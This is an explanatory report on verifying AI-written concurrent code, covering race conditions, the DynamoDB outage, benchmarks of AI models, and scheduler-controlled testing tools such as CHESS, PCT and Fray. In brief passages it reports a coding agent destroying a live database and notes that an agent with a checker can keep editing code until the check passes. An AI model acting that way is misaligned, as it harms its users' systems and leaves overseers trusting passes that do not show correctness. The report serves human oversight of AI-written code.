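# Verifying AI-written concurrent and distributed code: specification, model checking, simulation and fault injection

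## Why do review and ordinary tests miss bugs that depend on timing?

Concurrent code has several activities under way at once that can affect one another. Inside one computer, these are usually threads, which are separate sequences of instructions within one program that share its memory. In a distributed system, they are programs on different machines that share no memory and coordinate by sending messages. Databases, web servers, operating systems and cloud services all work in one or both of these ways.

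The steps of these activities can mix in many orders, each called an *interleaving*. A program may give the right answer under almost every interleaving and a wrong one under a few. A *race condition* is a bug in which the result depends on which of several concurrent steps happens first. Programmers mostly look for bugs through code review, in which a colleague reads the change, and tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Both often miss race conditions. This problem is worse when an AI wrote the code, because the people responsible for it may never have worked through its design. Stronger methods include running code under a scheduler that dictates the order of threads, simulating a whole system along with its failures, exploring every state of a simplified model, and writing a proof that a small program checks.

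In a distributed system, messages can arrive late or never, and machines can crash and restart. Threads on one machine mostly avoid these problems. *What Is a Distributed System?*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, stresses that such failures may affect only part of the system at any time, which is called *partial failure*. A machine that gets no reply cannot tell whether the other one crashed before doing the work, crashed after doing it, or is just slow. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) argues that partial failure and concurrency make distributed programs different in kind from local ones. It rejects the idea that a team could first write the program as if everything ran on one machine and handle crashes and network failures at the end.

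### A sum that comes out wrong

The standard small example is a counter that two threads share. It starts at 0 and each thread adds 1, so it should end at 2. The addition is one line of source code, but the processor carries it out in three steps: it reads the counter from memory into a private register, adds 1 there, and writes the result back. Here is one possible interleaving of the two threads' steps.

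| Step | Thread | Action | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | reads 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | adds 1 in its register | 0 |
| 3 | B | reads 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | adds 1 in its register | 0 |
| 5 | B | writes 1 | 1 |
| 6 | A | writes 1 | 1 |

Both threads did their work, but one addition vanished, which programmers call a lost update. The six steps can be ordered in 20 ways, and only two of those give 2, the ones where one thread finishes before the other starts.

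Such code can pass a test because some interleavings are much more likely than others. An operating system normally lets a thread run for a long stretch before switching to another, and a switch rarely lands inside those three instructions. In *Concurrency*, a textbook chapter by Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2021), two threads each add 1 to a counter ten million times. One run printed the correct total of 20,000,000, but two more runs of the same program printed 19,345,221 and 19,221,041. With a single addition per thread, which is closer to what a typical test would try, the program would nearly always print the correct total.

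The usual fix is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. A thread takes the lock before reading the counter and releases it after writing. This makes the three steps *atomic*, meaning no other thread that uses the lock can read or change the counter partway through.

### Names for the bugs and for the rules they break

The lost update is a *data race*, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes. Data races are a convenient target for tools but a poor definition of timing bugs. Lu, Park and colleagues (2008) point out that some data races are harmless and that a program without any can still be wrong. In *Learning from Mistakes*, their study of bugs in four large open-source applications, they sorted bugs by the assumption the programmer had failed to enforce.

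In an *atomicity violation*, other steps run in the middle of a sequence that the programmer meant to run as a unit. In MySQL, for example, one thread checked that a pointer held a value, another thread cleared the pointer, and the program crashed when the first thread used it.

In an *order violation*, two steps happen in the opposite order to what the programmer assumed. A thread in the Mozilla browser started a disk read and then set a flag meaning "read in progress", which other code would clear when the read finished. If the disk was fast enough, that code cleared the flag before the thread set it, and the thread waited forever for it to clear.

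A *deadlock* is a circle of waiting. For example, thread A holds lock 1 and waits for lock 2, while thread B holds lock 2 and waits for lock 1. In 7 of the 31 deadlocks that Lu and colleagues examined, the circle was a single thread waiting for something it already held.

The Mozilla bug is also hard to see in review. The line that sets the flag and the line that clears it are in different source files. Each makes sense on its own, and no single line is the mistake. To see the bug, a reviewer has to consider both files together and imagine a disk faster than anyone expected. People tend to read code from top to bottom, as one thread would run it. Lu and colleagues observe that programmers think the same way when they write it, and they found that many of the fixes were also wrong at the first attempt.

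Behavior is a bug only if it breaks some rule about what the system should do. An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as "no account balance is below zero". A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, such as two passengers getting the same seat. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. A test can catch a safety violation if it happens while the test is running. Liveness violations are harder to catch, because a test that stops waiting after 30 seconds can't rule out that the answer would have come in the 31st.

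### Why running the test again helps so little

Suppose two threads take 10 steps each. Their steps can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, one for each choice of which 10 of the 20 positions belong to the first thread. A third thread of 10 steps raises the count to 30!/(10! × 10! × 10!), about 5.6 trillion. At a thousand runs a second, trying each interleaving once would take roughly 176 years for a single input, and real threads execute millions of steps rather than 10.

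An ordinary test doesn't control which of these orders occurs, and repeating it helps little when the bug is rare. If a bug appears in 1 run out of 10,000, the chance that 100 independent runs all pass is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or 99%. A team would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. In a service that performs a million operations a day, with the same odds for each operation, the same code would fail about 100 times daily.

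Those figures probably overstate how well testing works. They assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs on one lightly loaded machine tend to produce much the same few orders. Production traffic is heavier and more varied. A failure that does occur may not recur, and trying to observe it can make it disappear. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, report that adding one logging statement can shift the timing enough to hide a bug in how threads interleave. To reproduce some of these failures themselves, they had to add artificial delays to the code.

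### Four events in the wrong order: the DynamoDB outage

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a race condition disrupted a large part of Amazon's cloud. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. The failure began in the software that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. DNS translates a name into the numeric addresses of the machines behind it.

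AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two components. A Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that each DynamoDB name should point to. Three Enactors pick up plans and apply them, running independently so that one can fail without harm. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. The events that night ran as follows, with two of the Enactors labeled A and B.

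1. Enactor A made its check, which passed, and began working through the list of names. It hit unusually long delays and kept retrying.
2. The Planner carried on and produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B took one of the newer plans and applied it quickly to every name.
4. Enactor B then began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At about the same time, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. The check that should have prevented this was long out of date.
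6. The clean-up deleted Enactor A's plan because it was so old. But that plan was now the live one, and every address for the name disappeared.

This is an atomicity violation spread over several machines. The check and the write should have been a single atomic step, but other operations ran between them. Since no two threads were sharing memory, a tool that looks for data races inside a program would have found nothing to flag. The deletion broke a safety property, roughly "never delete the plan in use". It also broke a liveness property, because it left the records in a state from which no Enactor could apply any later plan, and engineers had to intervene manually.

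Engineers restored the DNS records in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had been losing track of them. When it tried to re-register them all, the attempts timed out faster than it could complete them, and engineers had no established procedure for that. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. AWS called the defect latent, meaning that it was already in the system before the timing exposed it, and did not attribute the code to an AI.

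A test suite could have exercised the Planner, each Enactor and the clean-up thoroughly without ever delaying one Enactor long enough to trigger the failure. Given a backlog of newer plans, the failure requires only two Enactors and four events in a fixed order: A checks, B writes, A writes, B deletes.

### Most known bugs need very little

Concurrency bugs typically need only a few threads and operations to cause a failure. Lu and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs from MySQL, the Apache web server, Mozilla and OpenOffice, programs that can run hundreds of threads. For 101 of the bugs, the failure needed at most two threads. For 92%, forcing a particular order on no more than four memory accesses or lock operations guaranteed the failure.

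*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 200 bugs fixed between 2019 and 2023. Two threads or fewer were enough to trigger 98.5% of them.

Yuan and colleagues studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed data systems, including Cassandra, Redis and the Hadoop file system. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, and three input events were enough for 90%. Order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. One Hadoop failure involves three routine actions. A user stores a block of data, then appends to it, and then someone starts a second storage machine. The append changes the block's version number in one place but leaves the old number in a queue, so the machine holding the data rejects every request to copy it, and the block stays without a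 backup.

These 198 failures are of every sort, though, and most do not depend on fine timing. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% happen every time, given the right events in the right order, and that a unit test (a short test of one part of a program) could reproduce 77%. Of the 48 failures that hit all or most users, 92% came from bad handling of errors that the software had detected, in some cases by a handler that was empty or contained only a "TODO" comment. A team that skips ordinary tests of its error handling in favour of more sophisticated methods has its priorities wrong. The 51 failures that depend on timing as well as on events do call for more than ordinary tests.

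A bounded search is worthwhile because most known timing bugs depend on the order of only a few steps. Two threads of 500 steps each can interleave in more than 10^299 ways, but those 1,000 steps contain only about 41 billion groups of four, each with at most six possible orders. Most of the groups never touch shared data, so a tool can skip them. A tool that controls the schedule can therefore cover the small combinations methodically and should find most bugs like those already known.

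That qualification matters because all three studies drew on bugs that somebody had noticed, diagnosed and fixed. A bug that needs five threads and a dozen events in order is the kind that nobody diagnoses, so the samples probably make the typical bug look simpler than it is. All three studies also cover software from before AI agents wrote much code. An AI's mistakes are probably similar, since the locks, memory and networks are the same, but these studies can't confirm that.

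A bug that needs only a few threads can still be hard to trigger. In the Linux sample, 27.5% of the bugs appear only when a hardware device interrupts the processor at a bad moment, and 45% need hardware that the virtual machines of Syzbot, the main automated testing service for Linux, do not provide. Only 7.5% of the bug reports included a way to reproduce the failure. The bugs survived for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 for Linux bugs in general. Gong and colleagues could trace how 85 of the bugs were discovered. Developers found 56 of these by review, in-house testing or debugging, and automated tools found the other 29. Review by experts who know the code well does find these bugs, but in this sample it often took years.

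### Four tests of meaningful oversight

A stronger method can find more bugs without giving people real oversight of AI-written concurrent code. Four criteria are reasonable for judging whether it does.

1. The method finds bugs that competent reviewers miss. If it reports only what a careful reader would have spotted anyway, it saves labour, which is useful, but it adds no oversight.
2. Its verdict does not rest on the AI's word. An AI's explanation of why its code is safe is no evidence that it is, and a test that the same AI wrote may share the code's blind spot. Something else, such as a scheduler, a model checker or a proof checker, has to produce the result, and people need grounds to trust what it checked.
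3. People can understand the result and act on it. "Failed once in 30,000 runs" gives an engineer little to work with. A list of six steps like the one for DynamoDB, which anyone on the team can replay, is enough to fix the bug or to stop a release.
4. It reaches enough of the code that matters. A method can be flawless on a 200-line algorithm and still leave the service exposed, if the dangerous race is in the clean-up job that nobody thought worth checking.

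## How often does AI-written concurrent code contain such bugs?

The bug studies described so far cover code that people wrote. For AI-written code, the most direct measurements come from small exercises, and nobody has a reliable rate for real systems, partly because few researchers have looked. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 studies and sorted the bugs into eight categories. None is for concurrency, and deadlock appears only in the definition of "stability bugs". The studies rely heavily on Python and on public sets of short exercises, such as HumanEval, that don't involve multiple threads.

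### 115 textbook problems

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave 23 AI models 115 Java problems that call for several threads. They took 43 problems from a standard textbook on Java concurrency and had Google's Gemini write variations, keeping 72 after checking them by hand. A typical problem is to write a counter that several threads can increment safely. Each prompt sets a small number of threads and loop iterations and requires a complete program in a single file.

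A program first has to compile. Java PathFinder, a model checker, then runs it under different thread orders and looks for deadlocks, data races and uncaught exceptions (errors that the program fails to handle). The search goes no deeper than ten times the depth that a reference solution needs, and it stops after a time limit, which is nine seconds in the configuration that Huang and colleagues print. A program passes if PathFinder reports no problems.

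These are the results for the four best AI models. The error counts are for the first attempt.

| AI model | Passed at first attempt | At least one pass in three attempts | Deadlocks | Data races | Uncaught exceptions | Checker failed to finish | Did not compile, or used one thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 (77.4%) | 105 (91.3%) | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 (67.8%) | 91 (79.1%) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 | 1 |
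| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 (66.1%) | 85 (73.9%) | 6 | 5 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 69 (60.0%) | 95 (82.6%) | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 12 |

GPT-5 failed on 26 problems, but PathFinder reported only eight deadlocks and data races, or about 7 per 100 of its programs. The rate was about 10 per 100 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the exceptions may also be timing bugs, because the exceptions column includes both ordinary mistakes, such as using an object that doesn't exist, and errors that occur when one thread changes a list while another is reading it.

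The cases in which the checker, PathFinder, crashed or ran out of resources are inconclusive, but Huang and colleagues counted them against the program because the reference solutions had run to completion. Without those cases, Claude Opus 4.1 passes 78 of 100 and GPT-5 passes 89 of 111, so most of the gap between them disappears.

The published error counts also fall short of the number of failures. They total 22 of GPT-5's 26 failures and 28 of Gemini 3 Pro's 39. If every uncounted failure were a deadlock or a data race, GPT-5's rate would be 10% and Gemini's 19%.

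Some of the deadlocks are milder than the word suggests. In the one report that Huang and colleagues reproduce, two worker threads are waiting for another task, which happens when a program doesn't shut down its worker pool. The program never exits, which is a real defect, but the threads aren't waiting for each other's locks.

The results for three attempts are much better, with GPT-5 above 91%. But extra attempts help a team only if it can tell which one is right, and here the model checker was used to identify it.

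### What a pass is worth

A program can pass and still not do what the problem asked. Huang and colleagues picked 115 programs, covering all 23 AI models, from the 829 that had passed at the first attempt, and read them against the problem statements. They confirmed 106 (92%) as correct. Of the other nine, four sent wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that never interacted, and one had incomplete classes.

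One problem required threads to share a record of a server's status, but the AI-written program gave each thread its own record. Because the threads shared nothing, no race was possible, and PathFinder found no fault. It could have caught the mistake only if someone had written the requirement into the code as an assertion, a condition that the program checks as it runs, but the benchmark did not add any assertions.

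The audit relied on reading the code, which is a poor way to catch a rare interleaving, though it works well for errors such as a wrong variable. An atomicity violation in which each step takes the lock properly is not a data race, so both PathFinder and the readers could miss it. The 92% is therefore probably an overestimate where timing is concerned. Huang and colleagues did not audit the failed programs in the same way, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

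### From exercises to large codebases

The exercises also leave out much of what makes concurrency hard in practice. The prompt specifies that the code will involve several threads, and how many. Everything fits in one file, and problems that needed a database or outside libraries were excluded. In a large codebase, the hard part is often noticing that code elsewhere touches the same data, as in the Mozilla bug, where the two pieces of code involved were in different files.

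*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) draws the same contrast. It cites Jain and Purandare, who found that leading AI models reliably detected data races and deadlocks in small programs when they could see all the code. The debugging agent in the database study had to choose what to read from about 406,000 lines, and the order of events that caused the failure was not in the code. Writing a new function is a different task from debugging, but an agent that hasn't read the other code using a variable can't know that the variable needs a lock. Any given AI model probably has a higher error rate in large codebases than in the exercises.

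All four AI models in the table have successors, and there seem to be no published results for the newest ones on the same test. *ConcurBugBench*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, will use nearly 200 real bugs from Go, Rust, C and C++ programs, but was still unreleased in July 2026. It will test whether agents can find, trigger and repair existing bugs, which is a separate skill from writing code without them.

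### Do people make fewer of these mistakes?

No published study seems to have checked human-written and AI-written concurrent programs with the same model checker, so GPT-5's 7% can't be compared with a human figure. Experienced programmers might do better or worse on the same problems.

The nearest comparison uses static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) used the static analyser Semgrep to compare human-written functions from open-source projects with versions that AI models wrote from descriptions of them. For 280,518 functions in C, Semgrep gave 3,089 race-condition warnings for the human code, 3,739 for Qwen2.5-Coder's versions, 5,231 for those by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and 6,593 for DeepSeek-Coder's. The paper describes these as cases of "time of check to time of use", in which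 a program checks something and then acts on the result even though the thing checked may have changed in between, as in the fault behind the DynamoDB outage.

All three AI models are weak by late 2026 standards. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 200 C tasks. Its code produced 18 race warnings, compared with 9 for the human versions. If both were equally prone to such warnings, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The earlier AI models had also done badly on these tasks.

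CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* compares 320 AI-assisted open-source code changes with 150 written by people alone. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, problems with sequencing, missing dependencies and misuse of concurrency were nearly twice as common in the AI-assisted changes. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, and it is hard to tell who wrote a given change. The comparison suggests that AI-written code is somewhat worse, but it did not include tests of whether the suspect code could fail.

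### Warnings per million lines

The most widely available figures on newer AI models come from Sonar, which sells the static analyser SonarQube and so has a commercial interest in finding problems. Sonar gives each model more than 4,000 Java tasks and runs SonarQube on the answers. Carlsen-Phelan, in *GPT-5.5's biggest blind spot*, reports rates from 69 concurrency bugs per million lines for Gemini 3 Pro to 470 for GPT-5.2 High, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 133 and GPT-5.5 at 170. Sonar had earlier published several of the same numbers as "concurrency issues", which is the safer term. A later Sonar evaluation, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, puts GPT-5.6 Sol at about 350, roughly double the rate for GPT-5.5.

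A static warning establishes that the code contains a pattern known to be risky. One pattern that Carlsen-Phelan describes is double-checked locking. A thread checks whether a shared object exists, takes a lock only if it doesn't, then checks again and creates the object if it is still missing. Unless the programmer marks the variable `volatile`, Java may let another thread use the object before it is fully built. That is a real bug if two threads ever call the function at once, but the warning doesn't show that they do. Another rule flags a thread that sleeps while holding a lock. This may only slow the program down, or it may cause a deadlock if the event the thread is waiting for requires the same lock.

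Missed bugs matter more for oversight than false alarms. A static analyser checks only for the patterns in its rules, so a program with no warnings can still have a race condition.

The figures are also per line of all code, not per line of concurrent code, so an AI model that never starts a thread or takes a lock will score close to zero. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025), an earlier Sonar study, found that concurrency made up between 1.3% and 9.8% of the bugs flagged in five older AI models. Its percentages work out to about 41 concurrency warnings for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 5 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 may be more prone to concurrency bugs, or it may just have used threads more often. Sonar's figures also include no human-written code, so they can't show whether 470 warnings per million lines is a lot.

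### Tests that AI agents write

An agent that writes concurrent code often writes its tests too, but a test that never starts a second thread can't reveal a race condition. *ConCovUp* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the interaction between threads agent-written tests reach in nine open-source C and C++ libraries, which total about a million lines.

The measure counts pairs of places in the code that access the same shared variable, where at least one of the two writes to it. A test covers a pair if different threads reach the two places and access the same memory. Tests from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, covered 36.6% of the pairs on average. ConCovUp, a more specialised system that also uses AI agents, covered 68.1%.

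ConCovUp first lists the pairs by static analysis. An agent then works backwards from each access to find inputs that would reach it, and another agent writes the test, runs it and tries again if the test misses the pair. In one example, a table of stored items grows when it fills up, and the dangerous pair is one thread changing the table's size while another reads it. The agent works out that one thread should insert a new item and the other an item that is already present.

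A list of the pairs alone did not help much. Coverage with it was 39.2%, so most of the gain came from working out the inputs and retrying. Coverage also depended on the AI model. The full system reached 68.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.9% with GPT-5.4 and 28.1% with Kimi K2.5.

Full coverage may be impossible because static analysis also lists pairs that no real run can reach. But a test can cover a pair without the two accesses happening in the harmful order, and Cai and colleagues measured coverage rather than bugs found. Passing tests from a general coding agent are therefore weak evidence that concurrent code is safe.

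### Has such a bug caused an incident?

No public report seems to reliably trace a production incident to a race condition in AI-written code. The closest case comes from *FuzzingBrain*, an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) reports that during an exhibition round of a competition, a deadlock froze the system's submission service after a few hours. In another fault, several processes wrote to the same file, and the system sometimes submitted the wrong contents. AI had helped write more than 90% of the system's code, and the developers found debugging harder because they didn't know the code well. They don't say whether an AI wrote the faulty lines.

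Two other accounts have no independent confirmation. Rajan, in *From Hallucination to Production Bug*, describes pasting part of a function into GitHub Copilot and passing its suggestion on to a colleague. The suggestion conflicted with a lock in the part Copilot had not seen, and load testing exposed a race condition before release. Johal, in *War Story*, blames a suggestion from Claude Code for a deadlock that stopped a live service. Some documented failures involving coding agents were not caused by concurrency bugs. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code destroyed a website's live database after a setup mistake on a new laptop.

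The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the code is safe. Public accounts of outages often omit who or what wrote the faulty lines, and race conditions can take years to surface. If a bug that an AI agent wrote at the start of 2025 lasted as long as the average Linux concurrency bug that Gong and colleagues studied, it would be discovered in mid-2028.

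## What does testing under a controlled thread schedule find?

*Controlled concurrency testing* runs a test under a scheduler that chooses the order in which threads run, records that order and can replay it. The method has found bugs that survived years of ordinary testing, often by running tests the developers had already written. Most of the evidence comes from human-written code. Two projects from 2026 use AI agents, one to repair bugs and the other to guide the scheduler's search.

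### Taking over the scheduler

The tool inserts *scheduling points*, where a thread stops until the scheduler lets it continue. They usually come just before an operation that can affect other threads, such as taking a lock or writing to a shared variable. Only one thread runs at a time. When it reaches a scheduling point, the scheduler picks one of the threads that can continue and lets it run to its next point. If the test crashes, fails an assertion or leaves every thread blocked, the tool saves the list of picks to a file. Running the test again with that file repeats the failure.

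For example, the scheduler could force the lost update in the shared counter, and an engineer could step through it in a debugger as often as needed.

Controlling the thread schedule of real software without changing the software's behaviour is difficult. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Java. The tool puts an extra lock, called a shadow lock, around each of the program's own synchronisation operations. Its scheduler holds all the shadow locks at the start, so any thread that reaches one stops there. To let a thread continue, the scheduler releases that thread's shadow lock, but only if the real lock behind it is free. If no thread can continue, the program has deadlocked. Fray leaves Java's own locks in place, whereas several earlier tools replaced them with imitations, which often broke because the Java runtime uses the same locks internally. Fray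 slowed a set of small programs by a factor of about three.

### Trying the orders one by one

Some tools enumerate the possible schedules. After each run, the tool returns to an earlier decision, picks a different thread and runs the test again. Tools that can work this way include Java PathFinder, the model checker behind the CONCUR results; Loom, a Rust library; and CHESS, which Microsoft Research described in 2008. If the search finishes, it has covered every thread order for that test and input, within the tool's assumptions. It rarely finishes on a large program unless the tool can skip most of the orders.

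*Partial-order reduction* skips orders that can't make a difference. If two neighbouring steps belong to different threads and touch different data, swapping them leads to the same state, so the tool needs to try only one of the two orders. Two 10-step threads have 184,756 interleavings, but if only one step in each thread touches shared data, only the order of those two steps matters, and two runs are enough.

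CHESS also starts with the schedules more likely to expose bugs. It normally lets a thread run until it has to wait, and it first tries schedules with few *preemptions*, which are switches away from a thread that could have kept running. This fits the finding that most known concurrency bugs depend on the order of only a few steps.

In *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues tested a Microsoft library with CHESS after its nightly test had hung once following months of passing. CHESS found a deadlock in just over 20 seconds, on its 6,737th interleaving. One thread had signed up to process a group of two tasks, and a second thread began cancelling the group but was interrupted after cancelling the first task. The code never recorded that a cancellation was under way, so the first thread resumed and processed both tasks. Setting up the test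 and reproducing the bug took less than an hour, and Musuvathi and colleagues estimate that it would otherwise have taken days or weeks.

### A random search with a guarantee

Other tools, including Fray and AWS's Shuttle for Rust, mainly choose schedules at random. They can try very different schedules early on, while a tool that enumerates schedules may spend hours on variations of the same one. However, random choice can't guarantee that every schedule has been tested.

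Picking the next thread at random at every step can miss even simple bugs. Suppose a program has two threads, A and B, and a bug appears only if A takes 22 steps before B takes its first. If each thread is equally likely to be picked at every step, this happens about once in 4 million runs.

*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) proposed *probabilistic concurrency testing*, or PCT, which makes far fewer random choices. It defines the *depth* of a bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to trigger it. The Mozilla bug, in which one thread cleared a flag before another had set it, has depth 1. The MySQL bug has depth 2, because the second thread had to clear the pointer after the first thread's check and before its use. A deadlock between two threads and two locks also has depth 2. By the same count,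 the DynamoDB failure has depth 3, because A must check before B writes, B must write before A writes, and A must write before B deletes.

For a program with at most *n* threads and *k* steps in total, a search for bugs of depth *d* works as follows.

1. The scheduler gives the *n* threads different priorities at random, and keeps *d* − 1 lower priorities in reserve.
2. It picks *d* − 1 of the *k* steps at random as *change points*.
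3. It always runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. When the run reaches a change point, the thread that is running drops to one of the reserved priorities.

When *d* = 1, the bug occurs if step X comes before step Y. There are no change points, and giving Y's thread the lowest priority is enough to trigger the bug. That thread then runs only when all the others have finished or are waiting, so X happens first. Y's thread gets the lowest priority with probability 1/*n*. A priority just below that of X's thread may not be enough, because X's thread might be waiting for a lock held by a third thread with an even lower priority.

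Each further constraint requires a thread to pause just before one particular step. A change point achieves this if it falls in the right place, which has a chance of 1/*k*. The choices are independent, so the chances multiply:

P(one run finds the bug) ≥ 1/*n* × (1/*k*)^(*d* − 1) = 1/(*n* *k*^(*d* − 1))

The scheduler doesn't need to know the constraints. To prove the bound, Burckhardt and colleagues imagine a second scheduler that does know them and lowers priorities exactly where the bug requires. They show that this second scheduler always triggers the bug, and that the real one produces the same run whenever its random choices match the second scheduler's.

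With 3 threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, each run has at least a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding the bug. The chance that *N* independent runs all miss it is at most (1 − 1/3,000)^*N*, which falls to 5% at about 9,000 runs. At depth 3, the minimum chance per run is 1 in 3 million, and reaching the same 5% takes about 9 million runs. Fray completed about 25 runs a second on one benchmark program. At that speed, 9,000 runs take six minutes and 9 million take a little over four days.

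In practice, the chance of exposing a bug is often much higher than the bound, because a bug can usually be triggered in several ways. Burckhardt and colleagues ran several programs with known bugs a million times under each of three methods. Some of their results follow, given as the share of runs that exposed the bug.

| Program | Depth | Heavy load | Random delays | PCT, measured | PCT, guaranteed |
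|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT, a numerical benchmark | 1 | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Barnes, a physics simulation | 1 | 0.74% | 1.01% | 49.16% | 50% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| PBZIP2, a file compressor | 2 | 0% | 0% | 70.1% | 0.01% |
| Dryad, a data-processing system | 2 | 0% | 0% | 16.4% | 0.002% |

Barnes falls slightly short of the guarantee because the tool does not follow the algorithm exactly. Under strict priorities, a high-priority thread that loops while waiting for a low-priority one would freeze the program, so the tool sometimes lowers the waiting thread's priority.

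PCT also found two bugs in fewer runs than CHESS, which enumerates schedules. CHESS needed about 200 runs to find the bug in the work-stealing queue and about 1,000 to find the one in Dryad, while PCT found them on its 6th and 35th runs.

The bound is useful for oversight because it doesn't depend on who wrote the code. If a test of an AI-written program can trigger a depth-2 bug, enough runs will find it with at least the stated probability, whatever the AI said about its locks. But the bound doesn't show how deep the bugs are. If AI models tend to write deeper bugs than people do, which nobody seems to have measured, the same number of runs gives less assurance.

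### Old tests, new failures

Li and colleagues ran Fray on all 2,664 existing tests that start more than one thread in three widely used Java projects, Kafka Streams (which processes streams of messages), Lucene (a search library) and Guava (Google's general-purpose library). The tests all normally pass. Under Fray, 371 of them failed on some schedule, and Li and colleagues traced the failures to 18 distinct bugs. Developers had confirmed 16 of these and fixed 12 when the paper came out.

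Each test ran for 10 minutes, so one pass with one search method takes 444 hours of machine time. That is practical for a large project before a release, but too slow to run for every small change.

One Kafka bug had been in the code for about four years. A function that closes a stream checks whether the stream is already closed and then marks it as closing. If two threads call the function together, both can pass the check. One then finishes closing the stream before the other tries to mark it as closing, and an assertion fails. The developers already had tests that could trigger this, but the threads had never run in the order needed. They discussed possible fixes for more than a week and then redesigned how the stream moves between states. Fray found no new concurrency bugs in the repaired version.

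Only the search method *partial-order sampling*, which also gives new random priorities to threads competing for the same resource, found this bug within 10 minutes. PCT and a plain random choice of threads both missed it.

A Lucene test had failed occasionally since February 2024. Developers tried several fixes but could not reproduce the failure, and the bug remained for six months until Fray produced a schedule they could replay. Elastic, the search company, credits Fray in *Concurrency bugs in Lucene* with making such unreliable failures reproducible.

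The count of 371 failing tests overstates how faulty the code is. Partial-order sampling found 363 of the failures, and 204 of those involved timeouts. Fray lets a timeout expire at any moment, so it tries schedules in which one thread sleeps for 10 seconds and wakes before another has done anything. Java's rules allow this, but it almost never happens, and some developers declined to fix such cases.

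The tools also differ in how much real software they can run. Java PathFinder could not run any of the 2,664 tests, mostly because it lacks parts of the standard Java library. The debugging tool rr, which can shuffle threads at the operating-system level, ran nearly all of them but made only five fail.

### Fray as a judge of AI-written repairs

*Fray*, from CMU's PASTA Lab, takes little work to use. Its project page shows a developer adding a short annotation to an existing test. An AI agent can do the same, and the lab's *Spaghetti Bench* (February 2026) measures how much Fray helps. AI models had to repair 39 Java concurrency bugs, 28 in small programs and 11 in Kafka, with access to Fray in only some runs. The benchmark then used Fray to check every repair.

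On the small programs, GPT-5.2 succeeded 95.7% of the time without Fray and 100% with it. On the Kafka bugs, its success rate doubled with Fray, from 21.8% to 43.6%. These percentages are consistent with five attempts per bug, which would make the Kafka results 12 and 24 successes out of 55. Eleven bugs from one project are a small sample, but the gap between the small programs and the Kafka bugs fits the other evidence that large codebases are much harder for AI models than exercises.

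Fray did not help every AI model. Qwen 3 Coder did worse on the Kafka bugs with Fray than without it. A report of a failing schedule is useful only if the agent can work out what went wrong, and a weaker model may waste effort on the report or patch the symptom instead of the cause.

One of the small programs is a work-stealing queue. One thread adds and removes tasks at one end of the queue, and idle threads steal tasks from the other end. The usual danger is that both sides try to take the last task at the same time. An AI-written patch for this program passed 2,615 runs under Fray and failed on the next one.

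Fray does 1,000 runs by default, so a check that stopped there would have approved the patch. If the patch fails once in 2,616 runs on average, a check of 1,000 runs would miss the fault about 68% of the time. A single failure is a poor estimate of the true rate, but it suggests that an agent's report of "1,000 runs, no failures" is weak evidence, even under a controlled scheduler. A team should set the number of runs itself, based on the depth of bug it wants to rule out.

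The scores also depend on which bugs Fray misses. A patch counts as a success if Fray finds no failure, and an agent with access to Fray can keep changing its code until it passes. The 100% score therefore means that Fray found no failure in any of the 28 repaired programs, which may still contain bugs.

### An agent that directs the scheduler

Random schedulers use no knowledge of what the program is for. A person looking for a concurrency bug would read the code, suspect a particular pair of operations and try to make them collide. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) has an AI agent do this for C and C++ programs. The agent turns each suspicion into a short plan, and a controlled scheduler tries to carry it out.

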